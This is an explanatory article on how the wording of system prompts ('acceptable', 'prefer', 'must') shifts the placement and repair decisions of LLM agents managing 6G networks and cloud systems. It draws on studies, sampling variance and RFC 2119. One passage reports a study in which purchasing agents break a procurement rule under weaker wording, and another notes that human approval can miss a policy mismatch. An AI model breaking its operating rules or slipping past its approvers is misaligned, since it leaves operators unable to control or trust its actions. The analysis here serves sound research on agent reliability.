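# How wording changes in system prompts alter the decisions of LLM agents that manage systems

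## What a managing agent is and where its instructions enter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop of reading information, choosing an action and receiving the result. A managing agent is an LLM agent that decides how to configure, allocate resources to or repair a technical system, such as a mobile network or a company's cloud servers. For instance, it might choose which machine runs a service or how to respond to a fault.

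A managing agent works under a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request or data. People write system prompts in ordinary language, and part of the operating policy may exist only in the prompt. Conventional automation expresses thresholds as numbers and preferences as numerical weights, whereas a system prompt may express a preference through a single verb. This raises the practical questions of whether swapping one word for another changes what the agent does to the system, and how anyone could tell.

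### One placement decision

In an invented example, a factory operator asks a managing agent to deploy a service that inspects camera images and must respond within 20 milliseconds. Two sites could host it. The edge site, a small computer room near the factory, responds in 6 milliseconds and is 70% full. The regional data centre responds in 15 milliseconds and is 30% full. The agent's system prompt contains the line "Edge placement is acceptable for camera services."

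The agent's software combines the system prompt, the request, the readings from the two sites and a list of available tools into one text and passes it to the model. The model usually writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured line that names an operation and its details, such as "deploy, camera inspection, regional". Ordinary code checks that line and either carries out the operation or refuses it. If the deployment goes through, the software adds the new load and the measured latency to the text and passes it all to the model again, which then stops or makes another tool call.

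Both sites meet the 20-millisecond limit, so the limit does not decide between them. "Acceptable" allows the edge site but does not favour it, and the agent may well choose the emptier regional site. If the instruction were "Prefer edge placement for camera services", it would favour the edge site, with the same measurements and tools. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Empowered Intent-Based Networking for 6G*, built an agent for a sixth-generation mobile network that uses much the same inputs, with load, site type and latencies as the system state and policy in the system prompts.

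Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, write one step of such a loop as a formula:

dₜ ~ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P), and if dₜ is an action aₜ, then aₜ ∈ Aₜ(allowed)

Here dₜ is the decision at time t, which can be a query, a test, an action, a call for human help or a stop. The agent draws it from a probability distribution π that depends on the causes under consideration (B), the observations so far (O), the map of dependencies between services (G), operational knowledge (K), the tools (T) and the policies and permissions (P). The second half is a hard condition that any action must belong to the set the agent may take without a new human decision.

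The wording of the system prompt affects π, so changing it can change whether the agent places the camera service at the edge site or the regional one. It cannot move the service to a third site if code excludes that site from the allowed set. A limit stated only in the system prompt lacks this protection, because it is just another influence on π, and the model may misread it or give it too little weight.

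In a careful design the placement decision would divide roughly like this:

| Part of the decision | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the site answer within 20 milliseconds? | A numeric check in code |
| Does the site have room? | A capacity limit in code |
| Which sites can the agent reach at all? | Permissions and the tool list |
| Which of two qualifying sites should it use? | The model's reading of "acceptable" or "prefer" |
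| Does the request count as "urgent"? | The model's reading, unless someone has defined the word |
| Should it ask the operator first? | An approval setting or, where none applies, the model's reading |

*Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of systems that place and manage services across edge sites and cloud data centres. It divides each decision into observing the system, interpreting the request, planning, validating, selecting, authorizing, acting and checking the outcome, in that order. Language models mostly interpret and plan, while other components usually determine what is feasible and control execution. In LLMSched, one of the reviewed systems, the model proposes which machine should run which task, and a mathematical optimizer then refines the proposal under resource limits. A reworded instruction could change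 the proposals that reach the optimizer, but not the resource limits it applies. In ARM, another reviewed system, the model has more control because it selects and invokes repair actions itself through a restricted interface.

### How much authority the agents have

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. It has two main run modes. In Review mode the agent proposes an action, such as restarting a slow web application, and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. In both modes it also needs permission to access the resource. The approval step covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds further controls, the agent sends emails, posts to chat and queries outside data sources based on its own reasoning and the customer's written response plan, so the plan's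 wording matters more for those actions.

Microsoft reasonably presents this latitude as the advantage over a fixed script, because the same symptom may call for a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. The latitude is also why wording matters, since the agent, unlike a script, has to interpret its instructions.

Amazon's counterpart is AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent. According to AWS, it proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing the change, and runs nothing until a person approves. Customers also define which actions it may take in each account and with each tool. According to AWS's *What's new*, these operator-requested actions arrived on 25 August 2026, and those that create or modify resources are off by default. AWS's *Document history* lists a preview on 2 December 2026 of a networking specialist, an agent to which the main one passes networking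 questions.

Most research systems do not make changes themselves. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems and classified each by the strongest behaviour tested in it. Fourteen only advise, and a person decides and acts. Six choose their own queries but cannot change anything. Two can change a running system without fresh approval, within narrow limits. Nissist executes the steps its tooling supports and hands the rest to engineers, and STRATUS can roll back its own changes. Neither has evidence from a controlled comparison in production.

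Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, classified 13 operational systems and found a similar pattern, though with more systems close to taking action. One is a read-only assistant, seven are analysts that use tools, and five can draft changes or execute them within limits. Nobody had tested any of the five through the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

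These counts cover published work up to the summer of 2026, and Bilal and colleagues note that companies describe some of the agents they run only in engineering reports or not at all. Agents in industry may well have more authority than the reviews suggest. Still, the usual first effect of a changed word is probably a changed recommendation on somebody's screen. Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because "Regional data centre, 15 milliseconds, 30% full" looks sensible to the person approving it even if the policy's author wanted an edge site.

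### What system prompts contain

AWS's *Creating a custom agent* gives customers a pattern for writing a system prompt of up to 50,000 characters: a goal, an approach, constraints and the expected output. Its example includes the constraint "Read-only access — do not modify, close, or reassign investigations." The customer chooses the agent's tools in a separate step. If none of those tools can modify an investigation, the constraint is only a reminder. Otherwise, preventing changes depends largely on the model following it, so AWS advises customers to assign only the tools that the task needs.

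*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examines system prompts in general, using 407 of them from 62 vendors. Its classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy, so the typical prompt resembles an operating manual more than a statement of values. The wording is often loose. An off-the-shelf checker flagged vague quantifiers in 87% of the prompts, and 85 files contained language both about asking clarifying questions and about not asking them, though the two may apply to different situations.

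The collection has several limitations. Outsiders leaked or reconstructed 376 of the prompts, and only 31 were officially published, all by Anthropic. The classifier was right on 35 of 48 sample passages. Most of the prompts are for chat assistants and coding tools, so the collection is only indirect evidence about managing agents, and Patsakis and colleagues did not test whether differences between prompts change behaviour. The prompt may also not always be the main influence on behaviour. Zhao and colleagues cite operational work in which the interface for queries, actions and audit mattered more.

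### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Suppose someone edits the camera rule, runs the agent again and sees the service move to the edge. The edit may have caused the move, but the service might also have moved without it.

A language model does not produce a word directly. It assigns a score to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If only two tokens were in play, "edge" and "regional", and "edge" led by a score gap g, its probability at temperature τ would be

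p(edge) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ))

With a gap g of 0.4, the model picks the edge site in about 60% of runs at temperature 1, 69% at temperature 0.5 and 88% at 0.2. Changing the wording affects the choice by changing g. The decision margin is the model's lead for its chosen option over the next best one under the original wording. When this margin is small, a change in wording can easily change the decision. Real agents are more complicated because the model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it names a site, and one different token early on can lead to a different line of reasoning.

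Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models accessed through a provider's interface often give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. In a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison, the lab traces the problem mainly to varying load on the servers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server processes requests from different users in batches, and the size of the batch changes how the processor splits up long sums. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the total. For example, in double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place.

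A difference that small changes the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but a single different token can change everything generated after it. SGLang, a program for running models, offers calculation routines that remove this source of variation because their results do not depend on batch size. An operator who rents a model from a provider may not be able to use them.

Run-to-run variation is the difference in an agent's decisions between repeated runs of the same model, prompt and scenario. A scenario is a test case consisting of a request and a fixed system state. The state is fixed because the load on a live network would also change between runs. If an agent chooses one site 60% of the time and the other 40%, two runs of an unchanged prompt will produce different choices 48% of the time, so comparing one run before an edit with one run after it reveals almost nothing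 about the edit.

### Paraphrase and change of meaning

Even a reliable difference in an agent's decisions under two wordings can mean two different things. A paraphrase is meant to reword an instruction without changing its meaning. For example, "Place camera services at the edge if the edge has room" and "If there is room at the edge, camera services go there" call for the same placement in every situation. An agent that chose differently under the two would be responding to something its operator never intended, such as word order.

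Changing "acceptable" to "prefer" changes the instruction's meaning. One way to check this is to find a situation where the two wordings permit different choices, such as the factory example. Under "acceptable", either site complies. Under "prefer", choosing the regional site requires a reason, and a bit of spare capacity may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues describe edits of this kind as "seemingly minor lexical variations". The edits are short, but the number of words changed is a poor guide to how much the policy changes. Changing "may" to "must" makes an optional action mandatory, while a whole paragraph can be rewritten without affecting which choices are permitted.

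It is sometimes hard to tell whether two wordings are paraphrases. "Lightly loaded" and "not busy" look equivalent, but two engineers may disagree about whether a site that is 45% full is busy. Where the operator's own staff would disagree, a change in the agent's choice is weak evidence of a fault in the model, because the instruction didn't specify the answer.

The correct behaviour depends on how the wording change is classified. The camera service should stay where it was after a paraphrase, but it should normally move to the edge after the change to "prefer". An agent that still chose the regional site because it had spare capacity would then be ignoring its instructions.

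## The change from "acceptable" to "prefer" in a 6G network agent

The system prompt in the 6G study called regional data centres "acceptable" for services that tolerate some delay, and the agent kept placing those services on faster, more expensive sites near the users. Jiang and colleagues rewrote the instruction with "prefer", "avoid" and "mandate", though the rewrite changed much more than the verbs. The agent's average agreement with experts rose from 0.667 to 0.708, a net gain across the twelve test scenarios equal to half a point on one of them.

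### Three agents and a simulated network

The agent configures network slices, each of which is a portion of a mobile network reserved for one service. For each slice, it chooses a radio sector (the area that a set of antennas covers), a band of radio spectrum, and a node (the computing site through which the service's data leaves the mobile network). The node largely determines the latency.

Three LLM agents share the work. An orchestrator reads the operator's request, written in ordinary language. Its system prompt forbids it to make technical decisions. It has one tool for consulting a specialist and another for applying the configuration. The radio specialist recommends a band, and the core-network specialist recommends a node. Neither specialist has tools. Each receives the orchestrator's question and the network state, then returns a recommendation with a reason.

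The network state is a fixed data file rather than a real network. For each of five sectors, the file lists the number of active users, the load and the free spectrum. For each of four nodes, it lists the type, the load and the latency to every sector.

Some rules in the specialists' prompts set numeric thresholds. The radio specialist should favour millimetre-wave spectrum, which has high capacity but poor reach, when a sector has more than 10,000 active users. It should warn the orchestrator when a sector's load exceeds 80%. The core specialist should choose an edge node for services that need latency below 10 milliseconds and check that the node's load is below 85%.

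All three agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model Meta released in 2024, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Jiang and colleagues accessed it through the cloud provider Cerebras and set the temperature to 0. They ran each scenario three times and averaged the results.

The paper prints one decision in full. An operator requests a slice for a robotic assembly line at an industrial park, with latency below 5 milliseconds and high reliability. The radio specialist recommends mid-band spectrum because millimetre waves are vulnerable to obstacles and interference. The orchestrator includes that answer in its question to the core specialist, which compares the latencies from the park to four nodes (15, 3, 10 and 35 milliseconds). The core specialist recommends the 3-millisecond node because it is the only one that meets the latency requirement and is only 30% loaded. The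 orchestrator then applies the configuration.

With only one candidate left, "prefer" could hardly change that placement. For video or smart meters, several nodes are usually fast enough.

### The three service types

The benchmark has four scenarios for each of three service types. The types come from ITU (2015), a recommendation by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC) covers services such as remote surgery and the wireless control of factory machines. Enhanced mobile broadband (eMBB) covers people's use of data and media. Massive machine-type communication (mMTC) connects very large numbers of cheap devices that send small amounts of non-urgent data.

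| Type | Scenarios in the study | Latency need in the study | Utility weights: latency, spectrum, congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| URLLC | E-sports, factory robots, connected ambulance, augmented-reality maintenance | Below 10 ms | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| eMBB | Stadium 4K streaming, suburban home internet, highway patrol video, public Wi-Fi | 20 to 50 ms | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
| mMTC | Smart meters, farm sensors, crowd analytics, environmental monitoring | Seconds to minutes | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |

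The latency needs in the table are end-to-end. Official 5G targets look far stricter because ITU counts only the radio network's contribution to the delay. TelecomTV's *ITU agrees on key 5G performance requirements for IMT-2020* lists them as 4 milliseconds for eMBB and 1 millisecond for URLLC. ITU's newer framework for 6G has six service types, but Jiang and colleagues kept the older three, arguing that the same basic trade-offs underlie all six.

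### How the study scored a configuration

Human experts wrote one ideal configuration for each scenario. Semantic accuracy, the study's main score, compares the agent's configuration with it:

- 1.0 if the sector, the band and the node all match
- 0.5 if two of the three match
- 0 otherwise

Readers therefore cannot tell from a score of 0.5 whether the agent chose the wrong node or, say, the wrong band. The paper does not report the number of experts or whether they agreed with each other. It prints the expert configuration only for the assembly line.

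A second score, engineering utility, ignores the experts and rates the configuration by formula:

U = w₁ × latency score + w₂ × spectrum score + w₃ × congestion score

The weights are those in the table above. The latency score is 1 below 10 milliseconds, 0.5 from 10 to just under 30, and 0 at 30 or more. The spectrum score is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the band suits the bandwidth the service needs. The congestion score is the unused share of the sector's capacity. The assembly line's sector is 60% full, so its utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94.

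This formula is a poor test of the prompt revision. Regional placement is supposed to save money, but the formula has no term for cost. The regional data centre is also at least 30 milliseconds from every sector, so its latency score is always 0. Moving a video stream there from a nearby edge node lowers the utility even if the experts wanted the move. The paper does not report utility after the revision.

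Some of the published utility scores don't follow from the formula. The stadium sector is 88% full, so the highest possible score for an eMBB service there is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.47, but the published score for the stadium streaming scenario is 0.71.

### Results before the revision

Jiang and colleagues compared their system with three baselines: a single agent with the same tools and network state, a single query to the model with no loop or specialists, and a conventional program that matched keywords. They also removed parts of their system one at a time. The last column shows the averages as points out of 12, calculated from the published figures, to make them easier to judge.

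| System | Semantic accuracy | Utility | Approximate points out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, original prompts | 0.67 | 0.75 | 8 |
| Single agent | 0.62 | 0.74 | 7.5 |
| Single query | 0.58 | 0.66 | 7 |
| Keyword rules | 0.46 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| Three agents, generic specialist prompts | 0.58 | 0.73 | 7 |
| Three agents, no repeated loop | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6.5 |

The three-agent design scored about half a point higher in total than the single agent but used seven times as many tokens. Replacing the specialists' detailed prompts with a generic line about being a helpful 6G assistant lowered the score by about one point. The benchmark is so small that most of these comparisons depend on one or two scenarios.

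### What the revision changed

The agent matched the experts perfectly in three of the four URLLC scenarios but in only one of the eight eMBB and mMTC scenarios. Jiang and colleagues read the core specialist's reasoning and found that the specialist chose the node with the lowest latency whatever the type of traffic. They call this a "latency greedy" bias and trace it to the word "acceptable", which they think the model interpreted as "only use if nothing better exists".

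They had wanted the regional data centre to be the normal choice for services that could tolerate the delay. The revised prompt, as they summarise it, has three rules:

- Reserve edge nodes for URLLC traffic with safety-critical latency requirements.
- Prefer regional data centres for eMBB streaming, because buffering hides a delay of 30 to 50 milliseconds from the viewer.
- Mandate regional placement for mMTC services that tolerate long delays.

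The revision changed much more than one word. Unlike the original, the new version distinguishes between types of traffic. It also restricts who may use the edge nodes, gives a reason for the streaming rule and includes worked examples of correct regional placement. Any of these changes could have moved a service without the word "prefer". The worked examples seem to me especially likely to have done so, since they show the model the desired answer directly.

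The researchers report no test that changed only "acceptable" to "prefer", so the paper does not isolate the effect of that word. They also print neither version of the prompt in full, so nobody can run such a test from the paper.

The original prompt may not have been purely permissive. Elsewhere, Jiang and colleagues describe a core-specialist prompt that already tells the agent to recommend regional data centres for standard latency requirements, which the January version defines as above 20 milliseconds. They also list "prefer regional DC for eMBB traffic" among the rules they removed for the generic-prompt test, yet the full system in that test has the same score as the original prompt. They may have mixed up descriptions of the two versions. If not, the original prompt already contained directive wording and the agent failed to follow it, which would make the word "acceptable" a less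 convincing explanation for its decisions.

### Two scenarios under each prompt

The paper does not print the request for any eMBB or mMTC scenario, so the path from request to placement has to be pieced together from the network state, the rules and the scores. These are the latencies for the two sectors concerned:

| Node | From the stadium | From the suburb | Node's load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium edge node | 2 ms | 25 ms | 65% |
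| Factory edge node | 15 ms | 25 ms | 30% |
| Metropolitan hub | 8 ms | 15 ms | 50% |
| Regional data centre | 35 ms | 40 ms | 40% |

One example is the stadium's 4K video stream, an eMBB service. The sector has 45,000 active users, so the radio specialist's rule calls for millimetre-wave spectrum, and the 88% load should trigger a warning. All four nodes have spare capacity and are within eMBB's 50-millisecond latency limit. Under the original prompt, a specialist that always minimises latency would choose the stadium's edge node. The scenario scored 0.5. Under the revised prompt, the specialist should prefer the regional data centre, which has a latency of 35 milliseconds. If the experts wanted that node and the rest of the configuration was already right, following the new rule would raise the score to 1.0.

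For the suburb's smart meters, an mMTC service, the fastest node is the metropolitan hub at 15 milliseconds. This scenario also scored 0.5. Its utility of 0.52 suggests that the agent did not choose the regional data centre, because with the mMTC weights the formula gives a value that rounds to 0.52 for this sector only if the latency is between 10 and 30 milliseconds. The revised prompt requires the regional data centre, whose latency of 40 milliseconds would make no difference to meters that can tolerate a delay of several seconds.

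The paper does not report where either service, or any other, went after the revision.

The same calculation suggests a different error for the farm sensors in the rural sector. Their utility of 0.86 fits only a node at least 30 milliseconds away, but the fastest node for that sector, the metropolitan hub, is 25 milliseconds away. If the formula applies here, the agent did not choose the fastest node and may instead have lost its half point by choosing the wrong band, which a better placement rule would not fix. This is weak evidence because the formula fails for the stadium stream, but it is a reason to doubt that "acceptable" caused all seven imperfect scores among the eMBB and mMTC scenarios.

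### Half a point on one scenario

In the published results for the original prompt, four scenarios have a perfect score of 1 and eight have a partial score of 0.5. The total is 8 out of 12 points, an average of 0.667. The later average of 0.708 corresponds to 8.5 points. The simplest explanation is that one scenario went from partial to perfect.

Jiang and colleagues write that the number of perfect matches rose from 6 to 7. An increase of one fits the averages, but a starting count of 6 is inconsistent with their table. Six perfect matches would give an average of 0.667 only if four other scenarios were partial matches and two scored 0, and the standard deviation would then be about 0.39. The published standard deviation is 0.246, which is what four perfect and eight partial matches produce. "6 to 7" is therefore probably a mistake for "4 to 5". The net gain is half a point either way.

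They also write that the new wording "altered decision logic across multiple scenarios". This is harder to reconcile with the scores. A service that was only a partial match because of its node already had the right sector and band, so moving it to the experts' node would have added half a point. If three such services had moved, the total would have risen by 1.5 points unless other scenarios got worse.

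Some services may well have done worse under the revised prompt. The crowd-analytics scenario was the only mMTC service with a perfect score under the original prompt. The stadium could reach its utility of 0.91 only with the URLLC weights and a node less than 10 milliseconds away, so the experts had apparently chosen a fast node too. A rule that mandates regional placement for mMTC could have moved this service to the wrong place. The e-sports tournament may also have done worse, because the revised prompt reserves edge nodes for safety-critical traffic and a model could reasonably decide that a video game does not qualify.

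There are more innocent explanations. A service could have moved from one wrong node to another without affecting its score, or the specialist's reasoning could have changed while its choice stayed the same. Because each score is an average of three runs, the half point could also come from three scenarios that each improved in a single run. The claim that several decisions changed may be true, but the paper reports only the new average and the count of perfect matches, which do not support it. Results for each scenario under the revised prompt would settle the matter.

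The January version contains a much larger figure. In its discussion section, Jiang and colleagues cite a "projected" improvement from 0.667 to 0.917, which is 11 points out of 12 and would require six of the eight partial matches to become perfect. The October version replaces the projection with 0.708, so the measured gain was a sixth of the projected one. Either the placement rule caused fewer of the errors than the researchers thought, or the revised prompt did not fully correct the agent's behaviour, or it fixed some scenarios and broke others.

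The comparison also favoured the revised prompt, because Jiang and colleagues rewrote it to correct errors they had found in these twelve scenarios and then scored it on the same scenarios. They describe no test on new scenarios and do not say whether the worked examples in the new prompt resembled the test cases. Reusing the scenarios is a sensible way to check a repair, but it cannot show how the prompt would perform on requests its writers had not seen, where the gain could be smaller. A change in one scenario could also be ordinary run-to-run variation, even at temperature 0.

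The study's diagnosis of one badly specified instruction is still plausible, although its measurement is too small to confirm it. A prompt that calls the regional data centre "acceptable" leaves out the preference its writers had in mind, and reading the agent's reasoning was a good way to find that out.

### Vague prompts and over-detailed ones

Jiang and colleagues argue that a system prompt that is too concise is open to inconsistent interpretation, and they give the original "acceptable" as the example. A very detailed prompt costs more to run because the model has to process more tokens. It may also contain contradictory instructions, or rules that work for one network but fail on a more complex one. They expect the best level of detail to vary with the domain, the model and the deployment, and they leave how to find it as an open research question.

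The cost concern looks minor at the reported prices. One decision uses about 13,300 tokens across the three agents and costs about 1.3 US cents, so doubling that would matter only for a system that makes very many decisions. Contradiction and poor generalisation are more serious. The revised prompt may already have both problems, because its preference for regional data centres mentions eMBB streaming and leaves it unclear whether public Wi-Fi or home internet should follow the same rule.

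However, the experiment does not test the trade-off, because the revised prompt was both more detailed and more explicit about what the operator wanted. A prompt can be more explicit without being more detailed. For example, "Use the regional data centre whenever it meets the latency limit" is about as short as the original instruction but leaves the model much less to interpret.

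## What words of permission, preference and obligation tell a model

An agent can keep placing video on an expensive edge site without disobeying a system prompt that calls the regional site "acceptable", because "acceptable" only permits an option. "Prefer" ranks that option above the other permitted ones, and "must" rules the others out. Whether replacing one of these words with another should move a service depends on the agent's default choice and on which sites have room.

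### Three choice rules

Three sets and a score are enough to express the difference. F is the set of feasible options, such as the sites that are fast enough and have room. A is the set of options the policy already allows. R is the set of options the instruction names, such as regional sites. The score u(x) measures how much the agent favours option x before it takes the instruction into account. ∩ means "in both sets" and ∪ means "in either set".

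- **"R is acceptable":** choose the option with the highest u in F ∩ (A ∪ R).
- **"Prefer R":** choose the option with the highest u in F ∩ R. If that set is empty, choose the highest u in F ∩ A.
- **"Must use R":** choose the option with the highest u in F ∩ R. If that set is empty, no option complies.

"Prefer" and "must" lead to different decisions only when no named option is feasible. "Acceptable" leaves the default in place, and if the policy already allowed R, a sentence calling R acceptable changes nothing. A reader may still take the sentence as a hint, but it could suggest either encouragement or reluctance. Jiang and colleagues thought their 6G agent had interpreted such a sentence as reluctance.

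The rule for "prefer" matches a definition in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which describes a preference as a rule for choosing among "task-equivalent alternatives". An operator and an agent may judge equivalence differently. The operator may consider two sites equivalent if both meet the latency limit. An agent that treats every saved millisecond as better service would not, and could decide that the preference does not apply.

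### One placement under each word

In an invented example, a video service tolerates a latency of 50 milliseconds. An edge site has a latency of 5 milliseconds and a cost of 3, and a regional site has a latency of 25 milliseconds and a cost of 1. The policy allows both sites. The agent favours low latency by default, so u is −5 for the edge site and −25 for the regional one.

| Instruction | Regional site has room | Regional site is full |
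|---|---|---|
| "Regional placement is acceptable for video" | Edge | Edge |
| "Prefer regional placement for video" | Regional | Edge |
| "Video must run at a regional site" | Regional | No placement complies |

Under "acceptable", the agent pays three times as much for speed that the service does not need. Under "prefer" or "must", it sends the video to the regional site while there is room. Once that site is full, "prefer" lets the agent use the edge site, whereas "must" leaves viewers with no video. A saving of 2 does not justify losing the video, so an operator who only wants to save money should write "prefer".

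Anyone checking whether an agent respects "acceptable", "prefer" and "must" has to test it both when the regional site has room and when it is full. Testing only with room available cannot distinguish "prefer" from "must", and testing only with a full site cannot distinguish "acceptable" from "prefer".

An agent's default preference matters as much as the wording of the instruction. An agent that favoured low cost by default would choose the regional site under all three instructions as long as the site had room, so changing "acceptable" to "prefer" would have no effect. Two models could therefore understand the words equally well and still respond differently to the same edit.

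The rule for "prefer" is also stricter than what people often mean. They may mean a head start, a bonus b added to the score of every option in R. In the example, the regional site then wins if −25 + b > −5, so the bonus has to exceed the decision margin of 20 milliseconds. With a bonus of 30, the regional site wins at its present latency but loses if its latency rises to 45, though that is still within the limit. "Prefer" does not specify the size of the bonus, just as "lightly loaded" does not specify a percentage, so the model has to choose one.

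### MUST, SHOULD and MAY in internet standards

Engineers who write internet standards have a similar problem, because companies that have never spoken to each other must build compatible equipment from the same text. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually known as RFC 2119, addresses this by giving certain words fixed meanings.

| Word | Fixed meaning | Closest choice rule |
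|---|---|---|
| MUST, REQUIRED, SHALL | An absolute requirement | "Must" |
| SHOULD, RECOMMENDED | Valid reasons to ignore it may exist, but the reader has to weigh the consequences first | "Prefer", roughly |
| MAY, OPTIONAL | Truly optional | "Acceptable" |

SHOULD is only roughly equivalent to "prefer". If video SHOULD run at the regional site, the agent needs a valid reason to run it elsewhere, whereas the strict rule for "prefer" allows this only when no regional site is feasible. A full site is clearly a valid reason, planned maintenance in an hour might be, and saving twenty milliseconds that no viewer would notice probably is not.

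Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, later clarified that the fixed meanings apply only when the words are in capitals. In lower case, the words keep their normal English meanings. Standards that use the fixed meanings include a sentence near the beginning that refers to the definitions. If a system prompt has MUST in capitals but no such sentence, it is unclear whether the capitals mark a defined term or only add emphasis.

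Bradner also advises using these words sparingly, and only where systems could not otherwise work together or where behaviour could cause harm. By that standard, a rule that merely saves money on video would not justify a MUST.

### Whether models follow the logic

A basic test comes from deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, in which OA means "A is obligatory" and PA means "A is permitted". OA implies PA, but PA does not imply OA, and "not permitted" (¬PA) means the same as "obligatory not to" (O¬A). An agent that must use the regional site is therefore also permitted to use it, but permission alone does not oblige an agent to use it.

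*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 640 problems of this kind. GPT-4o answered 84% correctly when given only the question and 97% when the prompt included worked examples. Llama-3.3-70B, the model behind the 6G agent, scored 79% and 94%. Some of the errors came from puzzles about the word "or" where formal logic and ordinary intuition disagree.

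Surprisingly, most of the models often failed to infer that an obligatory action is also permitted. Llama-3.3-70B was the exception. The test's wording may partly explain these failures. In one problem that started from a duty to look after your health, GPT-4o rejected the conclusion that you "can choose to" do so because it interpreted that phrase, as many people would, to mean that the action was optional.

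In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether obligation words affect models' judgment of when a real obligation exists, which is different from knowing what follows from "must". They took about 445 everyday sentences that expressed no duty, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and a similar number that described someone's role and an action that might be part of it. They then added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" and asked models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning it expressed an obligation.

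For the everyday sentences, GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers rose from 2% to 98%, Llama-3.1-70B's from 1% to 86%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0% to 54%. Averaged across models, "must" produced "yes" answers 86% of the time and "have to" 64%. A hundred human raters also saw more obligation when "must" was present, but their average for everyday sentences rose only from 1.90 to 3.33 on a five-point scale, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The human scale started at 1, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but GPT-4o clearly reacted more strongly.

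Park and colleagues call this a bias, which is debatable because "I must play with the boy's cars" does express an obligation, however odd, and the question was about the sentence. When they asked whether a sentence mandated compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models answered "yes" to almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added word, but other models still reacted to it. The reaction also shrank when the prompt contained four labelled examples and a request to reason. The average rate for everyday sentences fell from 88% to 28%, while the rate for role-based ones stayed at 95%.

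They also replaced the obligation words with weaker ones: "recommend", "want", "consider", "suggest" and "encourage". These are the shares of role-based sentences that four models judged to express an obligation:

| Model | With "must", "should" and similar | With "recommend" and similar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 95% | 26% |
| Exaone-8B | 86% | 35% |

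Much of this drop is correct, because the replacement often changed what the sentence meant. For example, a statement that a technician "should" keep samples sealed became the technician saying "I encourage keeping samples sealed until testing". The yes-or-no format also gave the models no way to report a weaker duty. The result is still a warning to engineers who know RFC 2119, because RECOMMENDED means the same as SHOULD there, while these models treated "should" and "recommend" almost as opposites.

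Adding obligation words had no clear effect in the part of the study closest to a placement decision. In its 110 scenarios, someone has a duty and then an obstacle arises, such as a family emergency on the morning of a promised volunteer shift. The models had to judge whether the duty still held. The added words changed their judgments only slightly and in no consistent direction. A model can evidently recognise "must" as a sign of obligation without the word determining its judgment in a harder case.

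### When the model has to act on the word

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a purchasing agent that had to act on a rule in its system prompt rather than label sentences. The rule concerned an environmental regulation for purchases above $1,000. Suppliers with the relevant certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others and delivered more slowly. The prompt also told the agent to be cost-conscious, so it had strong reasons to choose uncertified suppliers by default. The study ran each model 25 times with each wording.

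When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. When it said that following the regulation was not mandatory, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash never chose one. Okamoto and colleagues count purchases from uncertified suppliers as non-compliant, but the rule for "acceptable" predicts them, because an agent that may use any supplier falls back on its default. Llama 4 Maverick still chose a certified supplier in 52% of runs and Mistral Small in 58%. The same prompt mentioned a general push towards certified suppliers, which gave some reason to choose one.

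The models' choices differed most for the words in between. With no fine mentioned, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier in 100% of runs under "expects", 8% under "recommends" and 0% under "encourages". DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 96% under "expects" to 78% under "recommends", and GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 100% under every verb. Only Grok's rate collapsed, although the paper's main text says DeepSeek's did too. With 25 runs, DeepSeek's drop could easily be chance.

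It is not obvious which model behaved best. In ordinary English, people may decline a recommendation, especially when following it nearly doubles the price, so Grok's behavior is defensible. GPT-OSS-120B treated a recommendation like a requirement, which is safe for legal compliance but could be wasteful in a placement policy. The effect of "recommend" varies much more between models than the effect of "requires".

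### Obedience and emphasis

A prompt edit can change an agent's decision by changing what an instruction means or by making the same instruction more emphatic. Added emphasis, like a paraphrase, leaves the permitted choices the same in every situation, so if the decision still changes, the agent is reacting to something other than the instruction's meaning.

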